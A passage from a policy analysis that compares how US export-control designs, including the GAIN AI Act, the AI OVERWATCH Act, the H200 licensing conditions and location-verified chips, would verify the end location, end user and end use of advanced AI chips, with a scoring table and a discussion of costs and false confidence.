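American ownership already works as a kind of trusted status. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. They need no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the sender meets reporting requirements.

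An American company does not have to apply or be vetted to qualify for this exclusion. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report, according to Morrison Foerster, whereas under Data Center VEU the operator reports. If the operator in the Malaysian example were American, it would receive its servers as quickly as it did before November, while a nearby Malaysian competitor would have to wait for a license.

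Resellers could abuse the exclusion by falsely naming an American company as the end user. BIS could easily catch this by asking the company whether it had received the chips. A diverter could also set up its own American company, which the shell-company experiment suggests is not hard. Whether such a company would count as headquartered in the United States depends on how strictly BIS and sellers apply the term.

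Bills in Congress would ask for more. U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) is mainly about giving American customers first refusal on chips that would otherwise go to China and other "countries of concern". It would also create the status of "trusted United States person". A company with this status could send chips to any country not of concern without a license, provided it kept them under its own ownership and control once they were in operation. To qualify, a company would have to:

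- take physical, cybersecurity and other measures to prevent diversion
- keep at least half of its computing power from these chips in the United States
- have no more than 10 percent of its ultimate ownership in the hands of an entity based in a country of concern
- pass an annual audit or provide an annual attestation.

The words "or attestation" could greatly weaken the last requirement. The Commerce Department would have 120 days to write the detailed standards, and it could insist on audits. If it accepted attestations, a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could install up to 500,000 of them abroad with only its own signed statement as evidence. The bill also does not specify what would end the status. Its condition on ownership and control applies only "once in operation", so it is unclear who would be responsible for chips still in a warehouse.

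The exemption would lift the license requirements in two sections of the export rules, but not the November 2026 control on remote access, which BIS put in a new section. Unless Congress changed the text, a trusted company would still need a license to supply a data center that rents more than about 760 H100 chips to Chinese companies. The bill would therefore leave the rule on end users in place, though it would do little to check compliance.

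The GAIN AI Act has drawn opposition for its other provisions. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the first-refusal rule would harm the global market for American chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the defense bill in October 2025, but the House did not.

The AI OVERWATCH Act contains a similar exemption, with rules on security, ownership, sourcing and audits and the same 10 percent limit, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. The bill would also terminate existing licenses for countries of concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls, approved it in January 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

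Both bills would suit large American cloud companies, which have a lot to lose and are probably not the main diversion risk. Neither bill would help foreign distributors or data centers, even honest ones.

### Conditions for buyers in China

Under the January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, the buyer's own compliance procedures are only one of several conditions for case-by-case review.

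An independent laboratory must test a sample of every shipment in the United States before export, and the laboratory picks the sample. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a company based in Macau or an embargoed country such as China, and must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time for any reason, and exporters that use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they choose another.

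These are the strictest independence rules in any of the designs, although the exporter still chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it. The laboratory checks only that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows. That would stop an exporter from shipping a better chip under the H200's name, but it would not verify where the chips go afterward.

The test has the useful side effect that chips qualifying under this rule must pass through US territory, unlike the server in the Malaysian example, so US customs officers can inspect them. A laboratory could also record the serial number of every chip in the shipment. Inspectors would need that list later, but the rule does not require one.

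A volume cap also limits the computing power of each model sent to China and Macau to half of what the company has shipped to American customers for domestic use. The 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved by May 2026 would fit under the cap only if American customers had received at least 1.76 million of the same models. The cap is one of the easier conditions to verify because BIS can check it from the seller's books. It limits how much harm diversion could do but does not help detect it.

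The remaining conditions concern the buyer, and the evidence for them is paper:

- The exporter must submit the buyer's procedures for screening its customers and describe its physical security.
- It must list any remote users that are based in China, Russia or six other countries, or whose ultimate parent is.
- It must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile or chemical or biological weapons uses.
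- If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant answers by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not require a visit after delivery or regular reports from the buyer, while Data Center VEU provides for both. The rule also has no procedure for withdrawing trust from a buyer, though BIS could refuse the next license.

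The condition on trained models is the most ambitious attempt to control end use in any of these schemes and the hardest to check, because someone can copy a model file in minutes. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, raises the more basic question of what outcome the new policy's controls are supposed to produce. Without an answer, officials cannot decide how much diversion to tolerate, and so how much checking is enough.

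### Buyers vouched for by governments, and chips that report their location

When Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, the companies signed a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

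Such assurances should help inspectors get in, as with Data Center VEU. But officials must negotiate this kind of trust through diplomacy, one buyer at a time. They would find it hard to withdraw the status over a minor breach when doing so could damage the whole relationship.

The Commerce Department is also promoting exports directly, and in March 2026 it invited industry groups to propose complete packages of American AI technology for foreign markets. These packages could include American security standards (Fudan University, 2026). A package with a common standard for access logs and inventory would be easier to audit than a data center assembled from many suppliers.

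Tao Burga's proposal on rebuilding.tech would certify the chip itself. BIS would ease restrictions on chips with built-in safeguards, starting with safeguards that need little new engineering, such as location checks. Chips that meter their own use or stop working without a valid license would come later. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* similarly predicts that location checks will bring "trusted trade" with American partners. Because a location check does not rely on a company's own statements, this design is harder to fool with paperwork than any of the others, but the check does not identify who is renting the chip.

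### How the designs score

The scores below are judgments based on the published terms, and they assume that officials and firms carry them out.

| Design | End location | End user | End use | Auditor independence | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sellers and carriers | Partial: until delivery | Weak: seller's screening | Weak: seller watches for red flags | Partial: officials test sellers, but carriers report on their own shipments | Weak |
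| Export auditors | Strong: visits after delivery | Partial: owner, and tenants only if the plan covers them | Weak | Weak if importers choose the auditor, strong if BIS does | Partial: depends on powering up servers |
| Trusted US persons (GAIN AI Act) | Weak: attestation may be enough | Partial: company's owners, not its tenants | None | Weak | Weak, though members have a lot to lose |
| US-firm exclusion in five countries | Weak: sender's reports | Weak: location of headquarters | None | None | Weak |
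| H200 conditions | Weak: destination on the license | Partial: list of remote users | Weak: written promises | Strong for the chip test, none for the buyer's answers | Weak |
| Chips with location tests | Strong once installed | None | None | Depends on who runs the servers | Partial: stolen keys could defeat it |

No design scores better than "weak" on end use, and those that give American firms the fastest treatment require the least checking. Export audits and ping-based location tests complement each other because auditors can inspect chips still in boxes, while pings can monitor installed chips between visits. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the two, with pings for initial detection and visits for high-risk exports and unexplained alarms.

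### Cost and sovereignty

The direct cost of checking is small next to the price of the chips, but the added work for BIS is a more serious objection. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that monitoring and enforcing license conditions will take more resources as licensed trade grows. A private auditor can discover that chips are missing, but only the government can open a criminal case or blacklist the buyer. BIS has taken months or years to close some of its own checks in China. If 5 percent of the 840 yearly visits per million chips raised a concern, BIS would have 42 new leads a year for every million chips.

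Any scheme that requires inspecting chips in person after delivery needs the consent of the country where they are. China showed in 2007 that it could withhold that consent. A host government may admit a testing company's local staff more readily than American officials, but it can also block or pressure those staff.

Harithas also argues that customs services exist mainly to collect revenue and ease trade, so they have little reason to spend money protecting America's lead in AI. The 2024 proposal therefore includes regional units of two to four BIS experts working with officers from partner countries, along with better software for finding suspicious shipments.

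The November rule relies more on threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security is considering import restrictions, new license requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Pressure can work, as it probably did on the offshore centers in the shell-company experiment. But the exclusion for American firms makes it harder to persuade other governments to cooperate. Malaysia's government, for example, would be enforcing rules that put its own data center companies at a disadvantage to their American rivals.

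### Small buyers

Small buyers would pay more for audits relative to what they spend on chips. At $3,000 per visit, one visit a year would cost a university laboratory with eight chips 0.75 percent of what it paid for them, about 150 times the average share in Aarne and Grunewald's estimate. The laboratory could probably still afford this, and auditors would visit small sites less often under Aarne and Grunewald's scheme.

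Eligibility rules could shut out far more firms than fees would. A new carrier could not show the five-year record that Harithas wants, and a Malaysian cloud company could never become a trusted United States person. These firms could still apply for ordinary licenses, but they might wait longer if BIS moved staff from ordinary applications to the trusted program. BIS could guard against this by publishing waiting times for both groups.

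Exempting small orders would help honest buyers, but diverters would split their purchases to stay under the limit. Harithas describes a front company that buys from several suppliers, always below the threshold that would trigger an alert. A central register of chips by buyer would expose that pattern if the buyer used the same name each time.

### False confidence

A certificate can do harm if it leads people to stop asking questions. Suppose 2 percent of certified buyers are diverting chips and a visit exposes half of them. After a clean visit, the chance that a buyer is diverting falls to about 1 percent. That is useful to know, but it does not justify skipping the next visit. A seller who saw only the word "certified" might treat the risk as zero, which is roughly what happened when a seller certified GAO's bogus distributor.

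Officials can also mistake a certificate for proof of more than it covers. The H200 rule requires a laboratory certificate for every shipment. The certificate covers only the chips' performance, but a reader could easily take it as proof that someone has verified the sale. Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, expects agencies to tighten enforcement after findings like those in the 2026 audit of BIS's China checks. The government might then stop relying on certificates that firms had paid for.

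BIS could state that a buyer's certificate does not excuse a seller from investigating red flags, so a company that ignored an implausible order would still be liable. It could also require each certificate to state what the auditor did and did not check, for example that the auditor powered up 40 servers on a given date but did not check the customers renting them.
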